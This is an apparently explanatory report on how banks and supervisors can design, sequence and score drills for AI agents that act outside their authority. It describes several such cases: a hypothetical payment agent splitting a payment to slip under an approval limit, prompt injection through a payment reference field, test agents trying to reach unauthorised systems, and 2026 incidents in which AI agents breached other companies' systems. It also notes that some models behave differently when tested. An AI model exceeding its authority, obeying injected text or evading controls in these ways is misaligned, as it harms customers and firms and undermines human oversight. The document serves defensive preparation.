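# Simulation drills for autonomous AI incidents in financial firms: design, scoring and use by supervisors

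## What a rogue-autonomy drill is and why supervisors want one

In a rogue-autonomy drill, a bank, an insurer or a market operator rehearses its response to an AI agent that acts outside the authority the firm gave it. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as payment systems or databases. The organisers simulate the agent's behaviour, and the people who would handle a real incident (operations staff, security engineers, executives and usually a lawyer) play their own roles. The firm's supervisor, the public authority that oversees it, may watch or take part.

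Financial firms have rehearsed cyberattacks and computer failures for many years, but drills about AI agents are new. The G7 and the Bank of England have announced exercises on AI-enabled cyberattacks, though as of mid-October 2026 no supervisor appears to have published results from a drill about a bank's own agent going wrong. Most of the method therefore comes from older kinds of exercise, and nobody has yet shown how well it works for agents.

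Financial firms already use AI agents, but more than half of the adopters in one survey were still running pilots. In that survey, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption of agents. According to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, that figure combines 29 per cent who were running pilots with 23 per cent who were scaling agents up or transforming their business with them.

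### What an agent does inside a financial firm

Payment repair is a good first example because it is routine and banks do a lot of it. A payment can fail because the sender mistyped an account number or the name doesn't match the account. Traditionally, a clerk looks up the customer, works out what the sender meant, corrects the message and sends it again. An AI agent can do the same job by reading the failed message, querying the customer database, comparing earlier payments to the same payee and releasing a corrected version.

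The running example is an invented bank. Its payment-repair agent may correct and release payments of up to £10,000 on its own, but a member of staff must approve anything larger.

In fraud screening, an agent receives an alert about a suspicious payment, checks the account history and which device the customer used, and holds or releases the payment. Releasing a fraudulent payment sends money to a thief, and wrongly holding a few thousand legitimate ones can leave people without their wages.

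A trading agent would read news and prices, choose a position and place orders within limits set by the firm. This example is somewhat ahead of current practice. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) cited evidence that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she said this could change quickly.

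### How an agent leaves its authority

An agent's authority is what the firm approved it to do. People tend to confuse this with what the agent's credentials let it do and what its current instructions tell it to do. Credentials usually allow more than the firm approved, and instructions can be wrong. In the invented bank, the risk committee approved the agent to correct errors in payment messages. Its login to the payment system also lets it edit payee records and schedule future payments, because the clerks who used to do the job needed to do both.

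An agent can exceed its authority by pursuing a legitimate goal through means that nobody approved. Suppose the invented bank tells its agent to empty the repair queue by noon, and a payment of £38,000 is waiting for a person's approval. The agent splits it into four payments of £9,500. Each one passes the £10,000 check, and the queue is empty by noon. The agent has bypassed a control that the bank relies on, even though there was no attack and the money reached the right account. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in October 2026 that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as quoted in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

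A faulty instruction produces a different failure, in which the model works correctly but the bank still pays people it is not allowed to pay. For example, an employee rewrites the agent's instructions to get through a backlog faster and leaves out the line about payments on hold for sanctions checks. The agent follows the new instructions and releases those payments.

Outsiders can also manipulate an agent. For example, someone could type a sentence into a payment's reference field, and the agent, which reads that field as part of its job, could treat it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The FSB's final report includes a case from a large life insurer whose agents proved open to this general sort of manipulation during testing. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), testers could get the agents to try to access unauthorised systems,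 and one agent tried to delete data files. These test results are good evidence that a real firm's agents can go wrong in this way, but weaker evidence about whether the controls around a live system would have stopped them.

A drill in which somebody else's agent attacks the firm from outside is not, strictly speaking, a rogue-autonomy exercise, because that agent has no authority to exceed, but it belongs in the same programme. Breeden called the growing ability of agents to carry out cyberattacks her "most proximate" concern for financial stability. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) mentions a hack on South Korean banks in which the attacker likely used an AI agent, according to the security company CrowdStrike. It also makes sense to rehearse the two kinds of incident together because staff looking at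 the first alert often can't tell whether their own agent has gone wrong or an intruder is using its login.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. Restoring last week's instructions fixes the sanctions error but not the poisoned reference field, which is still in the queue for the restarted agent to read again. The agent that split the £38,000 payment will probably find another way round the limit if the bank gives it the same goal again. If the attacker is outside the bank, switching off all the bank's agents may also switch off the one that screens for fraud.

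### Why the usual incident plan fits badly

In a typical incident plan, a monitoring tool raises an alert, an analyst investigates, an incident manager gets the right people on a call, engineers isolate the affected machine, and the firm restores service from a clean copy. This works reasonably well for a broken server or a stolen laptop, but nearly every step is harder to carry out when the incident involves an AI agent.

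Speed is the obvious difficulty. If an agent wrongly releases *r* payments a minute, with an average value of *v*, for *t* minutes, the money at risk is about *r* × *v* × *t*. If the invented bank's agent releases 30 payments a minute averaging £2,000, the exposure grows by £60,000 a minute and reaches £2.7 million after 45 minutes, which is a short time to find the right people and agree on what is happening. A clerk who made the same mistake once every three minutes would put £30,000 at risk over the same 45 minutes.

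During the incident, staff can only shorten *t*. The bank fixes *r* and *v* in advance, through caps on how fast the agent works and how much it may release. So if repeated drills show that the bank can't get *t* below twenty minutes, that is an argument for a lower cap as much as for a faster team. (The formula is too kind to some incidents. An agent that sends out a customer file has done most of its damage in the first second.)

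The agent also holds valid credentials. Much security monitoring is designed to flag unusual access, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or from the wrong country at three in the morning. The payment-repair agent logs in from the usual place and does the usual kind of task, but does it wrongly, so this monitoring may not detect it. Before revoking the agent's credentials, staff need to know which ones it holds and which other systems share them.

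Stopping the agent may not stop what it started. The agent may have scheduled payments for later in the day, created access tokens, launched a second agent to help with the backlog or left instructions in a file that another system reads. The useful goal in a drill is therefore containment, which means the firm has stopped the agent and everything it started from causing further harm. An engineer's report that the agent is off, even if true, does not establish containment. Verified containment also requires evidence that no process, credential or instruction the agent left behind is still active.

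Switching off the agent can itself stop a service. Once a bank has relied on a repair agent for two years, the clerks who did the job may have moved on, and those who remain may be out of practice. DIGIT lists the loss of staff skills among the risks the FSB identified. A fallback, meaning the manual or simpler process that keeps a service running while the agent is off, can be documented yet handle far less than a normal day's work. Breeden made a related point about cyber defence, noting that patching can cause disruption, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

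None of these difficulties is unique to AI. Ordinary trading software is fast, batch jobs hold powerful credentials, and a firm that turns off any important system loses the functions it performed. Methods from older exercises are therefore worth borrowing. But an agent's next step is also hard to predict from its last one. Engineers can read a faulty batch job's code and list what it will have done by noon, whereas they have to reconstruct an agent's actions from logs while it may still be acting.

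### Services, tolerances and the clock

Two terms from British rules on operational resilience help describe how severe an incident is. An important business service is a service to customers or markets whose disruption could cause them intolerable harm or threaten the wider financial system. Outgoing payments are a standard example. An impact tolerance is the limit a firm sets on tolerable disruption to such a service. Under the invented bank's impact tolerance, no customer's payment should wait more than four hours because of a fault at the bank.

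It helps to separate the phases of an incident because a firm can be quick at one and slow at the next. The times below are from a morning when the invented bank's repair agent starts to release payments twice. The kill switch in the fourth row is a prepared way to stop an agent or cut it off from other systems.

| Phase | What marks its start | Invented bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Onset | The agent first acts outside its authority | 10:00 |
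| Detection | A person or a monitoring tool notices something wrong | 10:20 |
| Diagnosis | Staff conclude that the agent is the source | 10:30 |
| Intervention | Staff use the kill switch | 10:45 |
| Containment | The last process the agent started comes to a halt | 11:25 |
| Verified containment | Staff have evidence that nothing is still active | 12:10 |
| Recovery | The service is back to normal and the backlog is gone | 16:00 |

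Between 10:00 and 10:45 the payment service looked healthy. Payments were going out, if anything faster than usual, and a dashboard that measured only availability would have stayed green while the bank paid people twice. The kind of disruption that the impact tolerance measures began when staff used the kill switch. A customer whose payment failed at 10:45 and sat in the queue until 16:00 waited five and a quarter hours, so the bank broke its own tolerance by stopping the agent. That may well have been the right decision. But a drill needs at least two clocks, one for the harm the agent does and one for the service customers lose, because an action that limits one can prolong the other.

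### What supervisors have said

The usual safeguard is a person who approves what the machine proposes. Breeden questioned this safeguard in her speech of 30 June 2026. She argued that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and possibly faster since, and that finance would probably become more autonomous and operate at greater scale and speed. Relying on a person to approve every agent action in such a system "is unlikely to be realistic", she said, and the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting the speech for Reuters, read it as a potential change of course after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

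The argument applies directly to drills, though Breeden didn't make that connection. If nobody approves each action beforehand, some wrong actions will take effect before anyone sees them, and the firm's safety depends on how it responds. Her own proposals mostly concerned the financial system as a whole. She wanted authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely and to improve the stress tests for it, and she raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market. The Bank was already running simulations in April 2026, when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes their focus as herding, the tendency of many trading agents to do the same thing at once. The simulations therefore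 cover how agents behave towards each other, but don't test whether a bank's overnight staff can shut one down.

The FSB's final sound practices, published on 15 October 2026, focus on individual firms. Four of the twelve practices cover governance across the organisation, and eight cover managing AI from selection to daily use. They are voluntary, and DIGIT notes that the FSB presents them as a flexible framework and expects more of large firms and critical functions. The final version is firmer on agents than the draft. According to CNA, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, and the FSB considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses.

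The FSB's position is broadly compatible with Breeden's, because a trigger applies only to some actions and Breeden thought it unrealistic to cover all of them. But a trigger can't catch an action that its designers failed to foresee. The invented bank had a trigger at £10,000, and the agent stayed below it four times.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion from its June draft that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and replaced it with a warning that agents do not reason like humans. This matters for any firm that wants to reuse its plan for a rogue employee, because that plan assumes someone who gets tired, fears being caught and works at one desk. The FSB also notes in the final report that agents' capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts" (quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). If so, a drill result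 can go out of date, because a bank that passes in March and connects its agent to a new database in May is then running a somewhat different agent from the one it rehearsed for.

The consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June, has the most direct wording on exercises. Its eleventh practice includes building AI-related cyber and technology risk scenarios into a firm's tests and exercises. According to DIGIT's summary, the final list keeps testing under the same heading. The practice supports drills in general terms and falls under cyber security, so a firm could follow it faithfully by rehearsing an outside attack without considering what its own repair agent might do.

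The June draft also predicted that human oversight would not keep up as agents multiply, and that firms would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and alert people when an agent exceeds its set limits. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* adds that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even then. This is sensible, but the monitoring system can miss problems too. Executives who answer for an agent they can't watch directly should probably find out in a drill what they would do if the monitoring system failed to alert them.

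In the United States, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's April 2026 supervisory letter on model risk (the risk of loss from wrong or misused models), does not cover agentic AI. Banks must still manage the operational risks of AI agents, but examiners can't use the letter to judge how a bank should validate or control them. Nevertheless, Anand and colleagues report, citing unnamed sources, that three top US regulators, the Federal Reserve among them, have been questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. They also report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks for better recovery plans.

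All of this raises questions that a firm will struggle to answer without a drill about its own agent, though none of it explicitly requires one. A bank can give the supervisor its policy on agents, its inventory and a diagram of the kill switch, but the supervisor still won't know whether anybody would use the switch in time.

### The two questions a drill answers

A drill can give evidence about how quickly the firm stopped the harm and whether people made sound choices along the way. It gives much less evidence about how likely the agent is to misbehave, because the organisers decide that it will. Testing the agent is a separate task, and it is hard because some models behave differently in tests than in real use, according to evidence Breeden cited.

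The invented bank could report its response time that morning as 45 minutes (the kill switch), 85 minutes (containment) or 130 minutes (verified containment), but it did not know the incident was contained until 130 minutes had passed.

Soundness is harder to judge because outcomes depend partly on luck. It makes sense to assess decision quality, which is how sound a choice was given what the decision-maker knew at the time, regardless of the outcome. For example, at 10:25, five minutes after the first alert, the duty manager knows that some payments have gone out twice. She doesn't know whether the repair agent has failed or an intruder is using its login. The fraud-screening agent runs on the same platform, so if she shuts the whole platform down, she will record an excellent time for stopping the duplicates, but the bank will make payments without fraud checks for the rest of the morning.

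## Choosing the type of exercise and who takes part

The invented bank's planners need to decide what they want to find out before they choose a type of exercise. They could rehearse the duty manager's 10:25 decision in a meeting room in one afternoon, but that would show only whether she believes she may shut the platform down, not whether the shutdown would work. An objective such as "raise awareness of AI risk" doesn't help them choose. They need a specific question whose answer could be no, such as "Can the night shift stop the repair agent within twenty minutes without waiting for an executive?"

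Four types of exercise are useful here. In a tabletop exercise, participants meet and say what they would do as a facilitator describes an unfolding incident. They don't operate any real system. In a simulation exercise, participants carry out their usual roles against simulated events, in real or compressed time. In an operational stress test, a supervisor describes a severe disruption and firms work out how it would affect their services and the financial system. In a live technical test, engineers or hired attackers act on real systems, or on a close copy, and observe the effects.

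The table lists some of the bank's likely questions against each type of exercise. Both the bank and the hours in the last row are invented, and the hours give only rough proportions.

| The bank's question | Tabletop exercise | Simulation exercise | Operational stress test | Live technical test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may stop the agent? | Good evidence | Good evidence | None | Little |
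| How long do staff take to decide? | A guess | Good evidence, if run in real time | None: the firm assumes a figure | Some, if staff don't know about the test |
| How long does containment take? | None | As good as the simulated systems | None: the firm assumes a figure | Good evidence for the systems tested |
| How long do customers wait, and who else suffers? | A guess | Some evidence | Good evidence, if the model is sound | None |
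| Staff time | 120 hours | 1,300 hours | 1,800 hours | 1,400 hours, plus the testers' fees |

### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise takes relatively little effort and is good at exposing disagreements about who may do what. For example, the facilitator announces that it is 10:20 and that nine customers have phoned about duplicate payments. The duty manager says she would ring the head of payments before stopping the agent. The head of payments says he had assumed she would stop it first and ring him afterwards. The session takes twelve people three hours, and a planner spends about 80 hours preparing it. That time is well spent if it removes a delay that might otherwise occur in a real incident.

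A discussion exercise can't measure true containment time, though, because there is nothing to contain. On the morning described earlier, the last process the agent had started kept running for 40 minutes after the kill switch was used. In a meeting room, an engineer would say "then I'd revoke its credentials", and might add in good faith that this takes five minutes, and the discussion would move on. Nobody would discover that the agent shares its login with an overnight accounting job, or that the only colleague with the right permissions is on a plane. An observer could time how long the group takes to decide, but this would be shorter than in a real incident because everyone is already awake and in the same room. The safest course is to record participants' claimed times as estimates and check them later by other means.

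Two American series show what tabletop exercises about AI have produced so far. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises in 2024 with companies, federal bodies and international participants. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to find out how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, what information companies and governments could usefully share when an incident involves an AI-enabled system, and where both sides' plans were weak.

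CISA turned the lessons into a playbook for cooperation during AI security incidents. It used the second exercise to test a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations, then published the finished playbook in January 2025. A bank could test its own plan the same way, while it is still a draft and people are not yet very attached to it. The stated objectives all concern information, procedures and plans rather than speed, which suits the format.

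RAND, an American research institute, used a more dramatic scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of the exercise. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

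Participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed the attack on China, terrorists or an AI agent acting on its own. They therefore put great weight on attributing the attack quickly. Many also thought that present capabilities would fall short, and that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so widely. The participants' priorities were rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

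The pessimism deserves somewhat less weight because the organisers had decided how far the agents would spread. The finding about attribution seems more reliable because it concerns how participants reasoned, and RAND drew it from four runs of the scenario. With only one run, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the scenario or from one forceful participant.

This only partly applies to a bank. A government that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it, whereas the invented bank can cap outgoing payments at 10:25 whether its own agent or an intruder caused the incident. The cause matters more for what the bank does afterwards. Observers of a tabletop exercise can therefore usefully watch whether the team finds the steps that make sense under either explanation and takes them before agreeing on the cause.

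### Simulation exercises

A simulation exercise includes the delays that are missing when everyone sits in one meeting room. The duty manager works at her own desk, sees a simulated dashboard and takes calls from people playing customers. She has to find the head of payments, who is in a meeting. People therefore take about as long to notice the problem, call each other and decide as they would in a real incident.

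If the organisers have decided that revoking the agent's credentials takes ten minutes, the measured containment time includes that assumption. Compressing time distorts the measurement further. When three hours of incident pass in one hour of exercise, a twenty-minute phone call takes up an hour of the scenario, and a competent team looks slow. Compression is fine for practising decisions and messages, but a bank that wants to time its staff should run the drill in real time.

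Britain runs simulations for its whole financial sector under the name SIMEX. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a partnership of authorities and industry that the Bank of England set up in 2015, develops and runs them. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes an exercise in which an infrastructure failure was so serious that the entire sector would have to shut down and restart. Firms and authorities used it to practise the Sector Response Framework, their arrangement for handling sector-wide incidents. In October 2026 CMORG ran another industry-wide simulation, on the loss of a global cloud computing provider.

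SIMEX is a good model for rehearsing coordination but a poor one for rehearsing a single bank's kill switch, because one payment-repair agent is a detail in a scenario where every bank has stopped. The invented bank would do better to borrow the method and run it on its own premises. This would still take about ten times as much staff time as the tabletop exercise. Forty participants for a six-hour day come to 240 hours, and ten controllers and observers add 60. Nearly all the rest is the work of three planners, who spend eight weeks building the dashboards, payment records and simulated customers.

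### Operational stress tests

In an operational stress test, participants start from a disruption and calculate its effects. Suppose 6,000 of the invented bank's payments need repair each day, and the clerks can handle 1,500 when the agent is off. A two-day outage leaves a backlog of 9,000. If the bank then restarts the agent under a cautious cap of 9,000 repairs a day, only 3,000 can go towards the backlog, which takes three more days to clear, making five days of late payments in total. The analysts can then work out which customers run out of money and which other banks were expecting some of the late payments.

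The British programme of this kind is the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, until recently called the Cyber Stress Test. In 2022 the Bank asked providers and users of a retail payments scheme to model an incident that corrupted data. In 2024 it moved to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to each other. Participants supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond, and the Bank examined how the disruption might spread through money, operations and public confidence.

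The Bank's Financial Policy Committee approved three objectives for CORST in July 2025: to understand weaknesses across the sector, to test how well firms can respond and recover alone and together, and to help firms improve their own approach to resilience. The 2026 test concerns the failure of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, and the Bank aligned it with that year's SIMEX. This pairing is sensible because one group can practise the response while another assesses the damage.

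The weakness of a stress test for an incident with an AI agent is that firms have to assume the containment time, so the test can't measure it. If an engineer guesses that the bank would stop the agent in 15 minutes, the test shows £900,000 at risk. Staff actually took 45 minutes, which puts £2.7 million at risk. Both calculations are correct, and analysts can't tell from the stress test which figure to believe.

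### Live technical tests

To find out whether revoking a credential locks the agent out, somebody has to revoke it and check whether the agent still has access. Most existing live tests in finance check defences against outside attackers. Under CBEST, the Bank of England's framework for intelligence-led security testing, specialists first study who might plausibly attack a firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems. Only a handful of insiders know about the test, so the security team responds as it normally would.

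The EU has made a similar method compulsory through its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Authorities identify the firms for which threat-led penetration testing is proportionate, and those firms must undergo it at least every three years unless their authority changes the interval. Testers work on the live systems behind several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. Detailed rules require the active attack to last at least twelve weeks, after which the attackers and defenders review it together.

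Such a test gives real times for real systems, which no other type of exercise can offer. It also takes a lot of staff time. If five people at the invented bank each spend a day a week on it for nine months, that comes to about 1,400 hours, and the bank must also pay the testers. A careless tester can cause the outage that the bank wanted to avoid, so testers normally stop short of serious harm. They show that they could have sent the money but don't send it, so no executive has to decide whether to halt payments while customers wait.

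The technique adapts well to a firm's own agent, though neither scheme was designed for one. The invented bank could give its testers the repair agent's login and ask them how far a misbehaving agent could get with it. It could also start a copy of the agent on a quiet Sunday, let it schedule dummy payments, activate the kill switch and see which payments still go out.

### Putting the exercises in order

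The bank needs more than one exercise to answer all its questions, and their order matters. In its 2020 non-binding elements for cyber exercise programmes, the G7 encourages authorities and firms to plan a series over several years, vary the format, raise the difficulty as participants improve and apply the lessons of each exercise to the next.

For the invented bank, a sensible programme might begin in March with a tabletop exercise to decide who may stop the agent. In May, engineers could trip the kill switch on a copy of the agent and time what follows. Planners would build those times into a simulation in September. Analysts would then use the simulation's results in a stress test, which would have to rely on guesses if the bank ran it first.

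When the bank connects the repair agent to a new database, the engineers should repeat the May test, which could take a day. Who is allowed to stop the agent probably hasn't changed, so the tabletop exercise can wait.

### Who runs the drill and who plays

Exercise control is the team that runs the drill, releases information and plays the roles of everyone who isn't taking part. Only this team knows the ground truth, the organisers' record of what is really happening in the scenario. It needs at least one person who understands the agent, but choosing that person is awkward because anyone who helps write the scenario can't also be surprised by it. In the invented bank, one engineer from the team that built the agent joins exercise control, and her colleagues take part in the drill. If it turns out that only she knows how to halt the agent, that is an important finding, and the bank shouldn't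 hide it by letting her help.

Observers write down who knew what and when, and they keep quiet. Experienced managers can find it hard to stay silent when a colleague rings the wrong person. A supervisor can also observe, but this makes the drill somewhat less realistic, since staff who see their examiner watching may escalate everything and report early. If the bank wants candour, it could run the drill once in private before inviting the supervisor.

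Executives and board members should take part in the drill rather than just receive a summary, because some decisions in an agent incident belong to them, such as whether to break an impact tolerance in order to stop the agent. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary on draft British guidance, the guidance would affect how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps to protect their firms. A senior manager who may have to defend such a decision to a supervisor should have made it at least once in a drill. Non-executive directors wouldn't normally be on the incident call at 10:25, so it is more realistic to bring them in later, when the chief executive has to explain what happened and ask for their support.

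Of all the participants, planners most easily forget the company that supplies the AI model. It may hold logs that the bank lacks, it can cut off access to the model, and it may know whether other customers have seen the same behaviour. Exercise control can play the provider, but a simulated provider tends to answer immediately and clearly, which a real one may not. A better drill has someone call the real support line, by prior agreement, to find out who answers.

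Inviting outsiders has precedent. AI companies took part in CISA's second exercise, and the Bank of England brings institutions it doesn't regulate into CORST as observers and advisers. Under the EU rules, a firm must make sure that an outside technology provider takes part in a threat-led test when the test covers the provider's services.

Even a cooperative provider may have little time for any one bank. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) considers a worst case in which suppliers can't support all the affected clients at once. That case concerns cyberattacks, but the same would hold if one faulty model update disrupted the agents of thirty banks. Exercise control can easily reproduce this by making the provider hard to reach for the first hour.

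### Compulsion and secrecy

CORST is voluntary. The Bank invites all systemic firms, meaning those whose problems could harm the wider financial system, to take part in rotation. Threat-led testing under the EU act is compulsory for the firms that authorities pick. CBEST falls between the two, because supervisors normally ask a firm to undergo it and banks are reluctant to refuse their supervisors.

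Firms are more likely to be honest in voluntary exercises. A firm that expects a penalty for a poor result will prepare for the test, send its best people and keep quiet about weaknesses such as a shared login. But firms with good controls are the most likely to volunteer, so the results may make the sector look better than it is. This objection has some force for AI agents, because a bank that has lost track of what its agents can do probably doesn't know that it should volunteer. Exploratory exercises reveal more when they are voluntary, but compulsion seems better suited to narrow technical questions, such as whether the kill switch works, where a supervisor can reasonably set a minimum standard.

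Participants also need to know who will see the results. A detailed account of how a bank failed to stop its agent would help a thief, and a leaked exercise message saying that payments are down could worry real customers. The Bank of England publishes findings from its cyber stress tests by theme, so other firms can learn from them without being told which firms did badly.

Agents create a secrecy problem that older exercises didn't have. If the repair agent can search the bank's shared files, it may find the scenario. There is evidence that some models behave differently in tests, which is a reason to keep the scenario from them. It is worse if an agent mistakes the drill for a real incident. A drill produces dozens of realistic messages telling people to release or cancel payments, and an agent that reads the mailbox may carry out those instructions. Writing "EXERCISE" in the subject line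 to warn people may not stop an agent, so exercise control should use channels that no live agent can read.

### What authorities have announced

In October 2026 the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to hold tabletop exercises on frontier AI, the most capable AI models available at a given time. The Indian Express reported that the finance authorities will devise the scenarios, test their own responses to AI-driven cyberattacks, and use the results to revise their manuals. They may invite private financial firms, depending on the scenario. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Financial Times, gave two possible scenarios: an attacker using AI to strengthen a cyberattack, and an attack on AI-related infrastructure.

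The newspaper's source compared the plan to testing pilots in a flight simulator. Tabletop exercises are a weaker test than that, because officials only have to say what they would do, whereas a pilot in a simulator has to fly the aircraft.

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes two exercises planned by the Bank of England, based on the Bank's Financial Stability Report of 26 November. In December 2026, financial authorities are due to practise coordinating their responses to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents. In 2027, the Bank will add a frontier AI scenario to CORST and examine how firms and the wider sector respond to the disruption and restore their services.

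The findings of the 2027 test may not appear until summer 2028. The Bank launched the current CORST in April 2026 and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027, and the 2027 test may follow the same timetable a year later. If the length of software tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, the pace Breeden gave for 2024, it will double about five times between the announcement and the findings. The lessons about what the models can do will probably be out of date by then, though those about coordination may still apply.

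### Attackers or the firm's own agent

None of these announcements mentions a drill about a firm's own agent. The G7 plan is explicitly about cyberattacks. In its July report, the Bank promises AI scenarios in "different forms of cyber and operational testing", but the three futures it sketches all depend on whether attackers find software weaknesses faster than defenders fix them. Business Quarter adds that the Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do.

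The Bank studies the agents that financial firms run, but mostly by other means. In July it was reviewing agents in payments and trading in detail and, with the Bank for International Settlements, building a simulated market in which to watch AI portfolio managers. By November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), its Financial Policy Committee was examining what happens when many agents react to the same information or to each other. Neither this work nor the Bank's earlier simulations of herding covers how a single bank would stop its own agent.

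Authorities have also treated cases of agents exceeding their authority as evidence about cyber risk. In the autumn the committee discussed AI models that had bypassed security controls during tests at their own developers, including OpenAI models that hacked into another AI company. According to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*, it concluded that firms should prepare for AI-related cyber and operational risks. The hacked company faced an attack, but the developer faced a rogue-autonomy incident, and a bank that runs agents could face one too.

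There are good reasons to put attackers first. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 per cent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. An attacker can also hit many firms on the same day, whereas a faulty repair agent at one bank is a local problem. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank and chair of the Financial Stability Board, has urged firms and technology providers to prepare for such simultaneous attacks.

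An incident stops being local when several banks build their agents on the same model. Suppose a provider updates its model overnight, and by ten in the morning the repair agents at five banks are splitting payments to stay under their limits. Each bank sees its own agent misbehaving under a valid login, while the authorities see five simultaneous incidents that look much like a coordinated attack. RAND's participants would have started by asking who was behind it. The scenario would fit the December exercise with little change, and it could also fit the 2027 CORST, whose description refers to "AI-related operational disruption". But a stress test would take each bank's containment time as given, so the banks would still have to measure it themselves.

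## Choosing a plausible and severe scenario

Participants need to believe that a scenario could happen at their firm, or they will spend the drill disputing it. It must also be bad enough to force choices they would rather avoid. Until recently, planners of a rogue-autonomy drill struggled with the first requirement because there were hardly any public cases of an AI agent exceeding its authority and harming another company, but several came to light in 2026.

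### The incidents of 2026

The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's real systems, which OpenAI had not intended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July, a weekend and the following Monday.

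Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent, but the company didn't yet know which model the agent ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

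OpenAI therefore took twelve days from the start of the main attack to recognise it as its own. It had also missed earlier chances. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff who investigated decided the test could continue.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, counts four other services as victims, and Axios reports that agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security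 monitoring tool.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July and that the tests went back to April. The public may therefore have learned of the first of these breaches more than three months after it happened. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, mentions further incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular. OpenAI said these incidents were separate from the Hugging Face breach, so a planner shouldn't treat them as one event.

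An earlier case harmed nobody outside the company. In March 2026, Alibaba researchers reported that an experimental agent had, without being asked, used some of the computing power meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Bloch's note for company boards, *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, describes the case and suggests that boards ask whether their firm has run a simulation of an autonomous attack.

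These cases show that agents can exceed their authority and that their operators can be slow to notice. They are much weaker evidence of how often a bank's agent would do so. OpenAI's models had fewer safeguards than its public products and a lot of time to work on problems chosen to test hacking. A payment-repair agent has a narrower job and should have stricter limits.

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported in November that several American banks had set up teams to examine their own systems after the July breach. Reuters' unnamed sources, cited in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, said no incident of this kind had so far affected a bank. This is only partly reassuring, because the sources can't know about incidents that nobody noticed. Their statement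 also concerns models that escape their developers' control, so it doesn't contradict the report that a criminal probably used an AI agent against South Korean banks.

### Five families of scenario

Most useful scenarios fall into one of five types. The services in the table are examples, and a firm would replace them with whichever of its own services depend most on agents.

| Family | Service at risk | First visible sign | Hardest decision | Capability tested |
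| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
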